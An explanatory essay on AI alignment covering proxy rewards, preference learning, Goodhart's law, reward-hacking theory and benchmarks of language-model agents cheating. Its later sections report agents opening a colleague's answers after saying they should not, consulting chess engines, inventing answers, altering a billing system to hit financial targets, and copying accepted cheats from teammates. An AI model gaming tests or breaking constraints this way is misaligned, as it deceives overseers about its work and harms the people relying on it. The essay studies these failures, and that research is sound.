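In the *common state*, the robot inspects the bench, and at each step it has a 1-in-100 chance of finding and picking up a mouldy peach. This takes it to the *means*, where it holds the peach and gets a reward of −1 because the peach drips on the customers. If the robot lets go, it moves to the *end*, where the peach lands in the bin and the reward is 20. The robot then goes back to inspecting. It can also choose to stay in either of the first two states.

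| | Inspecting | Holding the peach | Peach in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per round | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward per step | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Proxy reward per step | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Long-run value | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. No policy does better.

The only error in the third row's proxy is that it gives 1 for holding the peach instead of taking 1 away. Under the proxy, a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while holding the peach forever earns 1 per step. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore picks up the first mouldy peach it finds and never lets go. Its true average reward falls from 0.19 to −1 per step, the lowest possible under any policy. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for holding the peach has the same effect.

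When the long-run values are used as the reward, the robot has a much stronger incentive to hold the peach, which earns 18.6 per step, while a full round earns about 0.38. Even a blend of 93% true reward and 7% long-run value is enough to make it hold on to the peach. When the reward is made up entirely of long-run values, the robot fails whenever the end is worth more than about 1.01. The round is worth making only if the end is worth more than 1, so in this example the robot fails in nearly every case where the task is worth doing.

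It is this fragile because the robot can't return to the end often, since it has to wait for another peach to go bad, but it can stay at the means indefinitely, although doing so is worse than average. If peaches went bad faster, so that the robot had more than a 1-in-19 chance of finding one at each step, the proxy reward of 1 would do no harm.

Marklund and colleagues prove their result about slight confusion only for this example, and they say that their definition of confusion, an exact blend of reward and value, is probably too strict for real settings. But something similar has happened in practice. In 2018, researchers trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed at the top rung. In *Private Eye*, the agent paced back and forth under a window where a suspect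 was hiding.

Therapists treat obsessive hand-washing by asking patients to hold off washing for a minute, and then for longer and longer. A hypothetical AI therapist that had learned from professionals' choices between transcripts might come to value the one-minute successes for themselves. Cured patients leave, so the AI would get the most reward by never moving on to longer periods. Similarly, if people wanted a machine to shut down and it got a reward for each step towards shutting down, it would have a reason to keep taking such steps and never finish.

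### Changing the model of the chooser

If the trouble comes from a wrong assumption about how people compare clips, a natural remedy is to change the assumption. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far the actions in it fall short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, this is

regret = *V*(first state) − [total reward in the clip + *V*(last state)].

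In one example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so a person who added up the rewards in each clip would prefer the first. Most people would presumably prefer the second, as the regret model predicts.

To test the model, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van had to reach its destination without hitting a sheep, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 players. Regret predicted the choices better than total reward did, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.62 (guessing would give 0.69). The improvement is modest, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the choice people made from 54% to 57%. When the researchers trained vans on the learned rewards, both models gave near-perfect results with plenty of data, but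 with little data the regret model did so more often.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best course of action when they see it. This is reasonable for a van and a sheep, but less so for tasks that people want machines to do because they can't do them well themselves. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the map on the left, it will reappear on the right, near the treasure. She therefore prefers clips in which the robot heads left. A machine that models the map correctly, and assumes that she does too, will infer that she wants something on the left.

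The alternative scores a clip by its total reward plus *V*(last state), which is the reward the person expects after the clip ends, rightly or wrongly. The machine estimates her rewards and her beliefs as two separate sets of numbers. In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, it recovered the same reward from two simulated people with the same goal, although one believed that the robot could walk through walls. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to get reasonably close, which is a lot for such a small grid.

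Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the beliefs about what comes next then cancel out. This suggests that the shopkeeper should compare clips that both end with the peach in the bin, one in which the robot drops it at once and one in which the robot first holds it over the bench for a while. The method still assumes that her expectations depend only on where a clip ends and stay the same from one comparison to the next. So far, it has been tested only on simulated people who fit the model exactly.

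Using the wrong model isn't always harmful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the machine assumes they are adding up rewards. If the machine can give each action its own reward, it learns how far each action falls short of the best one. In the peach example, inspecting the bench and dropping the peach then score 0, and continuing to hold the peach scores about −1.2, so the robot lets go. Marklund and colleagues' learner could attach rewards only to states, so it rewarded being in a promising state as if that were an achievement. However, the 2023 paper also reports that agents trained on approximations of these shortfalls did poorly in tasks that end at a goal, and real data give only approximations.

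Another approach is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers getting people to compare clips in a way that fits the machine's model of their preferences. This makes the data easier to interpret, but people who have learned to judge by a formula may give answers that reflect their own preferences less.

### Inferring the goal behind a plan

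Cognitive scientists have a related method, *inverse planning*, which they developed to explain how people understand each other. The observer starts with a list of possible goals, works out how someone would act on each, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose the shopkeeper is equally likely to want a crate from the storeroom or the broom by the till. She walks past the till to the storeroom 90% of the time when she wants a crate, and 10% of the time when she wants the broom. If we see her walk to the storeroom, there is a 90% chance that she wants a crate.

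Later versions, as Rawat and Rust describe them, also infer what a person believes. She may come back from the storeroom with nothing because the supplier never delivered the crate. An observer who allows for false beliefs can infer that she wanted a crate and thought there was one, whereas an observer who looks only at results might conclude that she wanted nothing.

Inverse planning assumes that the person's goal is on the list of candidates and that its model of how people plan is roughly right. It also can't distinguish between two goals that call for the same plan, such as removing brown fruit and removing unsafe fruit in the shop that sold only bananas. In such cases, which goal the observer considers more likely depends only on the probabilities it started with.

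*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the same reasoning to a reward an engineer has written. The machine treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted. It assumes only that the reward leads to good behaviour in the situations the engineer had in mind. In their simulations, the engineer's training maps contained no lava, so the written reward didn't mention it. A robot that took the reward literally would cross lava on new maps, but one that allowed for other possible intentions and planned cautiously went around it.

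Such a robot could also cope when kiwis arrive. If its engineer wrote "remove brown fruit" with only bananas in mind, the robot should think it about equally likely that the engineer meant "remove unsafe fruit". If throwing away a safe kiwi gains 1 under the written rule and loses 3 under the safety rule, the average is −1, so the robot should leave the kiwi alone. This works only if the robot can consider safety as a feature and knows that kiwis are new. But a robot that is cautious about everything new won't be much use in a shop that changes its stock every week.

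### Staying unsure about the goal

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows its details. The assistant starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it by watching her, without ever having to settle on one. Its score depends on her actual goal rather than her approval, so it has an incentive to learn what she wants and none to deceive her.

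Until recently, researchers had solved such games only when there were about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built one with more than 10^400. A player builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1 point.

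A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. In AssistanceZero, one part of a neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search algorithm like those in chess programs uses both predictions to choose an action. With a simulated player, this assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%.

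Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert, and they needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. They were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The study did not include an assistant fully trained on people's comparisons, because Laidlaw and colleagues thought single moves in the game would be too hard to judge.

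The assistant relies heavily on its model of the player. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight such models, some of them based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Models that simply planned well for the goal predicted real players poorly and built much faster than people did. This is a reason for caution about inverse planning, which depends on a similar assumption. Models that imitated people predicted them best but built too slowly. Models that combined planning and imitation produced the best assistants.

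The game also made the person's part easy, because players saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint. They knew exactly what they wanted and had no reason to change their minds. The house was the end by definition, whereas someone who builds a wall to keep the wind out might prefer a hedge. This assistant could learn only that the person wanted a wall.

Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a machine from treating means as ends. Suppose the peach robot is 93% sure of the true reward and gives a 7% chance that the long-run values are the reward instead. Averaging the two produces the same blend as before, so if the robot simply maximises the average, it will hold on to the peach. It does better only if it can learn more before it commits, for example by noticing that the shopkeeper is trying to pull the peach from its gripper. To interpret her pulling correctly, it again needs a model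 of how she acts.

### Asking "what for?"

A machine could also ask people why they made a choice. Marklund and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the assistant could learn her reason with one question.

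A rough answer can be enough. In the peach example, the robot goes wrong only if it assigns a reward of more than about 0.2 to holding the peach. If the shopkeeper says it should pick peaches up only to bin them, the robot can set that reward to zero or less without knowing exactly how much she dislikes the dripping or values a clean bench. It might not have learned this from thousands of comparisons, because under the usual formula they would all have supported the wrong conclusion.

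Formally, though, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the question, because speaking is something people do and a planner can produce false answers as easily as bad choices. There is also evidence that people's answers are unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. None of the shoppers who favoured the stockings on the far right mentioned the stockings' position. The robot also has to know what Alice counts as healthy, and health may itself be a means to something she hasn't mentioned.

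So asking moves part of the problem into language, where it is probably smaller. The robot needs to assume that people's explanations are mostly true and that it understands their words roughly as they do. People make both assumptions about each other, and both are easier to check than an assumption about how someone weighs the future when she compares two clips. The robot can show the shopkeeper a clip of the means without the end, such as one where it holds a mouldy peach all afternoon and never bins it. Her objecting would support what she said. If she doesn't mind, the robot should ask again, since she may only have wanted the peach off the bench.

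## What goes wrong when the stated goal is almost right?

Even a robot that asks good questions will probably end up with a goal that leaves something out. Suppose it has learned that the shopkeeper wants sound fruit on the bench, but neither of them has mentioned waste or price. She may never notice the omission if the robot makes only small improvements, but it could put her out of business if it pursues the goal as far as it can.

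### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). His remark, now called *Goodhart's law*, is better known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

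*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four forms of the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. Suppose the shopkeeper buys apples by their shine, because fresh apples tend to be shinier.

- **Regressional:** shine and freshness don't match perfectly, so the shiniest apple in a crate is usually not quite the freshest.
- **Extremal:** the match holds only among ordinary apples, and the shiniest apples of all are made of wax.
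- **Causal:** shine doesn't make an apple fresh, so polishing one achieves nothing.
- **Adversarial:** a supplier who knows her rule polishes his old stock.

*Embedded Agency* says the regressional form seems the easiest to handle, because a buyer can allow for the imperfect match. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because nothing looks wrong until the buyer leaves the ordinary range.

How much harm a faulty measure does depends partly on how large its errors can get. Suppose a fruit wholesaler's quality score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Crates that score 4 points above average are then truly better by 2 points on average, so higher scores are still worth pursuing. But if a clerk occasionally adds a zero by mistake, the top score on a long list is almost certainly a typing error, and the crate is probably of ordinary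 quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how likely extreme errors are. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it does harm. The law is weak in the clerk's case, but it would be strong if the sellers of the worst fruit were adding the zeros.

### Leaving out waste and price

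In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when leaving something out of a machine's goal does unlimited harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the machine's proxy counts only some of them. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point she can get more of one attribute only by giving up some of another.

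A machine that maximises the proxy can gain more of what the proxy measures by giving up some of any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum. So if the machine ever reaches a stable state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level.

Suppose the shopkeeper wants three things from her fruit bench: sound fruit, thrift (throwing little away) and low prices. An attribute at level *x* is worth 1 − 2^(−*x*) to her, so each further step up adds less value, while each further step down removes more. Going from 0 to 1 adds 0.5, but going from 0 to −1 subtracts 1, and going from −1 to −2 subtracts another 2. Money and labour are limited, so the three levels can't add up to more than 0.

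Her fruit is poor now, but she wastes little and charges little. She tells the robot only to improve the fruit. It starts throwing out anything with a mark on it and ordering more expensive stock, so for every two levels she gains in soundness, she loses one in thrift and one in low prices.

| | Soundness (the proxy) | Thrift | Low prices | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
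| Step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1.25 |
| Step 3 | 4 | −2 | −2 | −5.06 |
| Step 4 | 6 | −3 | −3 | −13.02 |

The first step is a real improvement, and someone who stopped watching there would conclude that the proxy works. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls without end. Adding thrift to the proxy wouldn't solve her problem, because the robot could still raise prices indefinitely. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of these as the proxy, and optimizing each pair eventually lowered the total.

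Their theorem requires two conditions. First, for any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person below any given level of value.

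Both conditions matter in this example. If each level were worth the same as the last, trading thrift for soundness would leave the shopkeeper as well off as before, however far the robot went. If thrift and low prices could never fall below −1, the robot would have to stop at step 2, where she is worse off than at step 1 but still better off than at the start. A real robot can't waste more fruit than she buys, so unlimited loss is an idealisation. In practice, one should expect her welfare to rise and then fall.

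### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A more careful proxy might count everything and just be a little coarse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any such proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

*J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′) and *J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′),

where *J* is the expected total reward. With an unhackable pair, moving to a policy with a higher proxy score can never make things worse.

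In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't partly clean a room, because the kitchen alone can never outweigh a difference in the rooms that count.

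This safety disappears if the robot can randomize its actions. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher under the proxy, even though the owner prefers the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this happens in every environment. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because total reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state. If policies can vary smoothly, the robot can shift those frequencies slightly in many directions. When the proxy and the true reward rank policies differently and neither is constant,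 some small shift raises one total and lowers the other. The result also holds among policies that score almost perfectly, because they can vary smoothly too.

If the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line. It also extends the impossibility result to machines that have the right reward but a slightly wrong model of the world. Over large sets of policies, a machine using such a model will almost inevitably rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

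Under this definition, one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny or no training process would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues accept that this is arguably too strict, and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. But their theorem does mean that a reward for a narrow task, such as clearing a bench, can't be a perfectly safe stand-in for everything the shopkeeper cares about. Experiments are needed to find out how often machines exploit the difference between the two, and how badly.

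### Cheating by current systems

In 2016, researchers reported that an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Today's agents are language models that use tools, and they can often access the systems that grade them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) concludes that every available action that raises the score is in effect part of the task.

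*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of work, including mathematical research, creative writing and board games. In most of them, the agent was meant to do the work itself but could find a clue to a shortcut, such as another candidate's answer. It counted as cheating only if the agent acted on the clue. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 46% and GPT-6 Astra at 47%. After seven of its protein designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 located a colleague's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them because using them would misrepresent its abilities, but opened the file in its next step.

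These rates show what agents do when honest work keeps failing, and in some tasks it could never succeed. In a jigsaw task, for example, the checker rejects the correct number of pieces. On tasks with more natural shortcuts, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found much lower rates for 13 mostly older models, from 0% to 13.9%. But models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

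Developers can apparently reduce cheating in a particular area. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for reward hacking in 3,810 attempts that had passed their tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, they confirmed it in the following shares of the tasks each model had passed:

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
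|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The models didn't all run under the same conditions, which may explain some of the change. Models that stop cheating also fail some tasks they used to pass, which removes those tasks from the count. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the cheating rate still fell from 67% to 11%.

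The improvement doesn't seem to carry over to other kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra also cheated in 0% of the software engineering tasks in CheatBench, but it cheated in 90% of the mathematical research tasks. Either its developers had addressed cheating in software tasks specifically, or it no longer acted on the opportunities to cheat in those tasks. Either way, good behavior in one area is weak evidence of good behavior in another.

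Most of these figures also depend on language models that read records of the work and decide what counts as cheating, a common practice that *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes as underdeveloped. Luo and colleagues checked their model judges against two human reviewers. The judges matched the reviewers in all 31 cases where the reviewers agreed, but the reviewers disagreed in 8 of 39 cases, so the boundary between cheating and legitimate work isn't sharp.

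Training by reward probably contributes to the problem. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a file that should have described a task was empty, and some models invented an answer because the grader checked only the format. The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Cheating rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier rate, and the increase was much larger in coding tasks than in other tasks. They also cite evidence that rewarding this kind of cheating in training makes models more likely to sabotage code and oversight.

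### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of the agents working alone cheated. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

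Catching cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem (70% compared with 32%). The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also put single cheaters into networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

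In these experiments, some agents read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who didn't read it. The two groups also differed in whether they had teammates, but lone agents in the first experiment also rarely cheated without the sentence. The sentence only described the grading, and the instructions still included the rule against cheating, but many agents apparently treated passing the tests as what mattered.

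### Does it help to say what the metric is for?

Describing a test's purpose might discourage cheating, just as describing its grading can encourage it. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in another researcher's chess test. They changed the stated aim from measuring the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs to measuring its chess ability with other players. The agent could reach a chess engine from its workspace. Consulting the engine during the game counted as cheating, although the test left unclear whether such help was allowed. GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of its games under the first wording and in 15% under the second. For Claude Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 30% to 0%.

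These effects are large, but each figure comes from only 20 games. The new sentence also changed both the purpose of the test and its difficulty, since it removed a demand that no agent could meet by its own play. An agent may cheat less when its task is possible, whatever the task is for.

Phan and colleagues also added short reminders to the CheatBench tasks, which gave these average scores:

| Agent | No reminder | "Submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
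|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

The first reminder comes closer to stating a purpose, because it specifies whose ability the task is about. It was slightly less effective than the plain prohibition for three of the agents, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher with the reminder than without it.

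*HarvestBench* (2026) tests a case closer to the missing waste and price. Agents deliver crops in a game and can run over animals on the way, but they aren't told that the animals count. Claude Sonnet 5 killed animals at a rate of 19%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 7.5%. When the researchers told the models that the treatment of animals was part of the score, both rates fell below 1%. Telling them only that they were being evaluated brought Sonnet down to 10% and made no clear difference to Haiku. Naming the forgotten value worked very well, but it did so by adding the value to the metric, which helps only with values the designer remembers.

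An agent may break a rule to improve a metric even when it would refuse a direct order to do so. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a hospital billing task in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused a direct order to reach a financial target by overcharging. When the instructions only offered an incentive to do well financially, it altered the billing system to allow higher charges. The researchers suggest that a direct order makes the conflict obvious, while a focus on performance figures can distract an agent from safety norms.

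None of these experiments isolates the effect of stating a purpose. A clean test would keep the task, score and prohibitions the same and add only a sentence such as "we count the rotten items you remove because we want customers to be able to buy safe fruit". On the present evidence, telling a machine what a metric is for seems worthwhile, but relying on that would be unwise. The theorems still apply if the machine turns the purpose into a number and maximises that. "Safe fruit for customers" doesn't mention price either, so it helps only if the machine works out that customers have to be able to afford the fruit.

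### Stopping early

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, people must prevent reward hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting optimisation. Making the environment harder to exploit is one way to restrict policies. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes of this kind reduced cheating by 88% without making agents worse at their tasks. But Luo and colleagues found that after they blocked one recorded exploit, agents could still reach the same protected information by another route. A fix therefore needs to be tested with fresh attempts.

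Limiting optimisation means accepting a good result without searching for the best one. In the bench example, stopping at step 1 would have been ideal. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the proxy rises by the same amount at every step. To find the turning point, the shopkeeper would have to measure the true value, and if she could do that, she wouldn't need the proxy.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids choosing a stopping point. It starts from a range of ordinary behaviour, such as what a human shop assistant might do in a day, and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth. Each of those days is then at most ten times as likely as it was for the assistant, so the average harm is at most ten times what the assistant would cause. This guarantee depends on the starting range, which may not exist for work that nobody has done before. A robot that stays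 within ordinary behaviour also gives up most of the benefit of being better than an assistant.

### Leaving other things alone

A penalty for side effects directly discourages the machine from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine leaves everything outside the proxy unchanged, and the proxy values the rest correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. Suppose the shopkeeper's proxy includes soundness and thrift, and the robot leaves prices at their starting level of 1. The robot then does best by setting soundness and thrift to −0.5 each. This raises the true value from −2 to about −0.33, close to the best possible value of 0, and further optimisation cannot reduce the true value.

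A robot told to leave other things alone would have to know what those things are, and nobody listed them. Researchers have tried penalising any large change to the world instead, but useful work also changes the world. If the proxy includes only soundness, a robot that may not change thrift or prices can't improve the fruit, because every improvement requires changing one of them. Someone must decide which side effects are acceptable, and that requires much of the knowledge missing from the goal.

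### Deferring to people

The third approach is to let people correct the goal as they see the results. An assistance game builds this in by keeping the machine uncertain about what the person wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a simpler arrangement, in which a person checks the results at regular intervals and can give the machine a new proxy or switch it off.

Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the machine off immediately, because it could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first check. But if the machine destroys nothing without using it to improve the proxy, and changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks, the person can always improve matters by asking for whatever she currently values most at the margin. At the start of the bench example, a little more soundness is worth eight times as much to her as the same amount of thrift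 or low prices, so she should ask for soundness. At step 1, a little more of any of the three is worth the same, so she should tell the robot to stop. If the machine also leaves unmentioned attributes alone, and at each check she names the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, the process eventually reaches the best possible state.

Some models decline problems they can't solve when given the option. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't do, and the rate of invented answers fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar option worked less well in their coding tasks.

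Wiener's objection applies here too, since a fast machine may finish before anyone can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the machine must also not interfere with the person's ability to change its goal. And the person has to monitor attributes that the proxy leaves out. A shopkeeper who checks only the bench will see better fruit every day, and may not learn about the waste and the prices until her customers have gone elsewhere.

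## Do language models follow the letter or the purpose of an instruction?

A shopkeeper who can't check everything a machine does has to rely on it to follow the purpose of her instructions as well as their wording. People expect this of each other, although they don't always do it and sometimes disagree about whether the purpose or the wording matters more.

### How people read rules

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the wording settles most cases by itself. The rule clearly bans cars, even if people might argue about roller skates. Fuller asked about a working army truck that residents want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. It is plainly a vehicle, but it endangers nobody, and Fuller thought it obvious that the rule allows it. He concluded that nobody can apply even a simple rule without considering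 what it is for.

Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida tested this argument in experiments. They gave 200 volunteers cases about four rules, including the one about vehicles and one that bans shoes in a house to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes violates the text of the shoe rule but not its purpose, and a barefoot guest with muddy feet does the reverse. Volunteers had an estimated 62% chance of saying that someone had broken the rule when only its text was violated, and a 22% chance when only its purpose was. Volunteers with legal training showed the same pattern.

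In another of the experiments, a restaurant bans dogs because they annoy customers. Nearly everyone thought that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, but people split almost evenly on a guide dog, with 48% saying that it did.

People's preference for the text depends partly on what else they are asked. In an experiment with 364 people, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that a person had broken a rule. Some also had to say whether the person was morally to blame, and their ratings averaged 4.58 for text-only violations and 3.45 for purpose-only violations. Without the question about blame, the averages were 3.46 and 3.54, which is no real difference. The researchers suggest that people who have already judged someone's morals take the question of whether he broke the rule to be about its wording.

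Sticking to the text of a public rule lets strangers predict how others will apply it and gives officials with poor judgement less room for error. These advantages matter less when a shopkeeper instructs her own assistant, because few other people need to predict what the assistant will do, and the assistant can ask her what she meant.

### Loopholes

Someone who exploits a loophole understands what another person wants and deliberately acts on a different reading of their words. *Loopholes* gives an example from the Russian revolution of 1917, when officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill workers. The Cossacks formed a line but kept their horses still while the marchers ducked under them.

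In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) surveyed 260 parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so before. One child, told "you need to do some reading", read a single sentence. Among children who had stopped, the habit typically began at age five or six and peaked at seven or eight. *Learning Loopholes*, which covers four studies with 733 participants, also reports that loophole use begins at five or six.

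People seem to get into less trouble for using a loophole than for refusing outright. Bridgers and her co-authors had 55 adults rate stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused or found a loophole. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults expected a loophole to get the child into 0.65 points less trouble than a refusal and to upset the parent 0.68 points less. *Skirting the Sacred* repeated the comparison with 360 people and found that they judged a loophole to be as bad as open defiance in moral matters.

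*Loopholes* reports that people expect loopholes mainly when two people's goals conflict and refusing would have bad consequences. A language model that misses the point of a request may have no such conflict with the user. In that case, it more likely failed to work out what the user wanted than exploited a loophole.

Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, argue that reward hacking isn't cheating, because a program that maximises a badly chosen score hasn't worked out what its designer intended and then chosen to ignore it. When they asked language models to invent loopholes, only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could do so reliably, though later models can do much more.

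### How models judge rule-breaking

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan gave 13 language models cases like the one about shoes in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025, extended August 2026). Models might have memorised the published cases, so the researchers also wrote matching new ones after the training data of the first four models had been collected. They compared those four models with 115 people.

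Both text and purpose affected every model's answers. The models rated their agreement that someone had broken a rule on a seven-point scale. In the new cases, breaking the text raised agreement by about 2.6 to 3.5 points, and breaking the purpose raised it by about 2.4 to 3.2. The text had somewhat more influence in the published cases, where breaking it raised agreement by 3.1 to 4.2 points, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 for the purpose. People also gave the text slightly less weight in the new cases. The researchers had designed the two sets to be equivalent and hadn't expected a difference, so a model could hardly have copied this pattern from an earlier paper.

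Models differ in how strongly they favour a rule's text over its purpose. In a version with yes-or-no answers and an instruction to think for 15 seconds, Claude 3 Opus said that someone had broken the rule in 98% of cases that violated only its text and 24% of cases that violated only its purpose. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 70% and 49%. Among more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text about an eighth less weight at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, while most of the others didn't change detectably.

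Language models can recognise a conflict between the text of a rule and its purpose, and resolve it much as people do. But the test cases stated each rule's purpose, for example that a restaurant banned dogs to stop them disturbing customers, so they tested whether models could weigh a purpose but not whether they could work one out. The models were also judging someone else's conduct, which is easier than acting well themselves.

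### Understanding the user and doing something else

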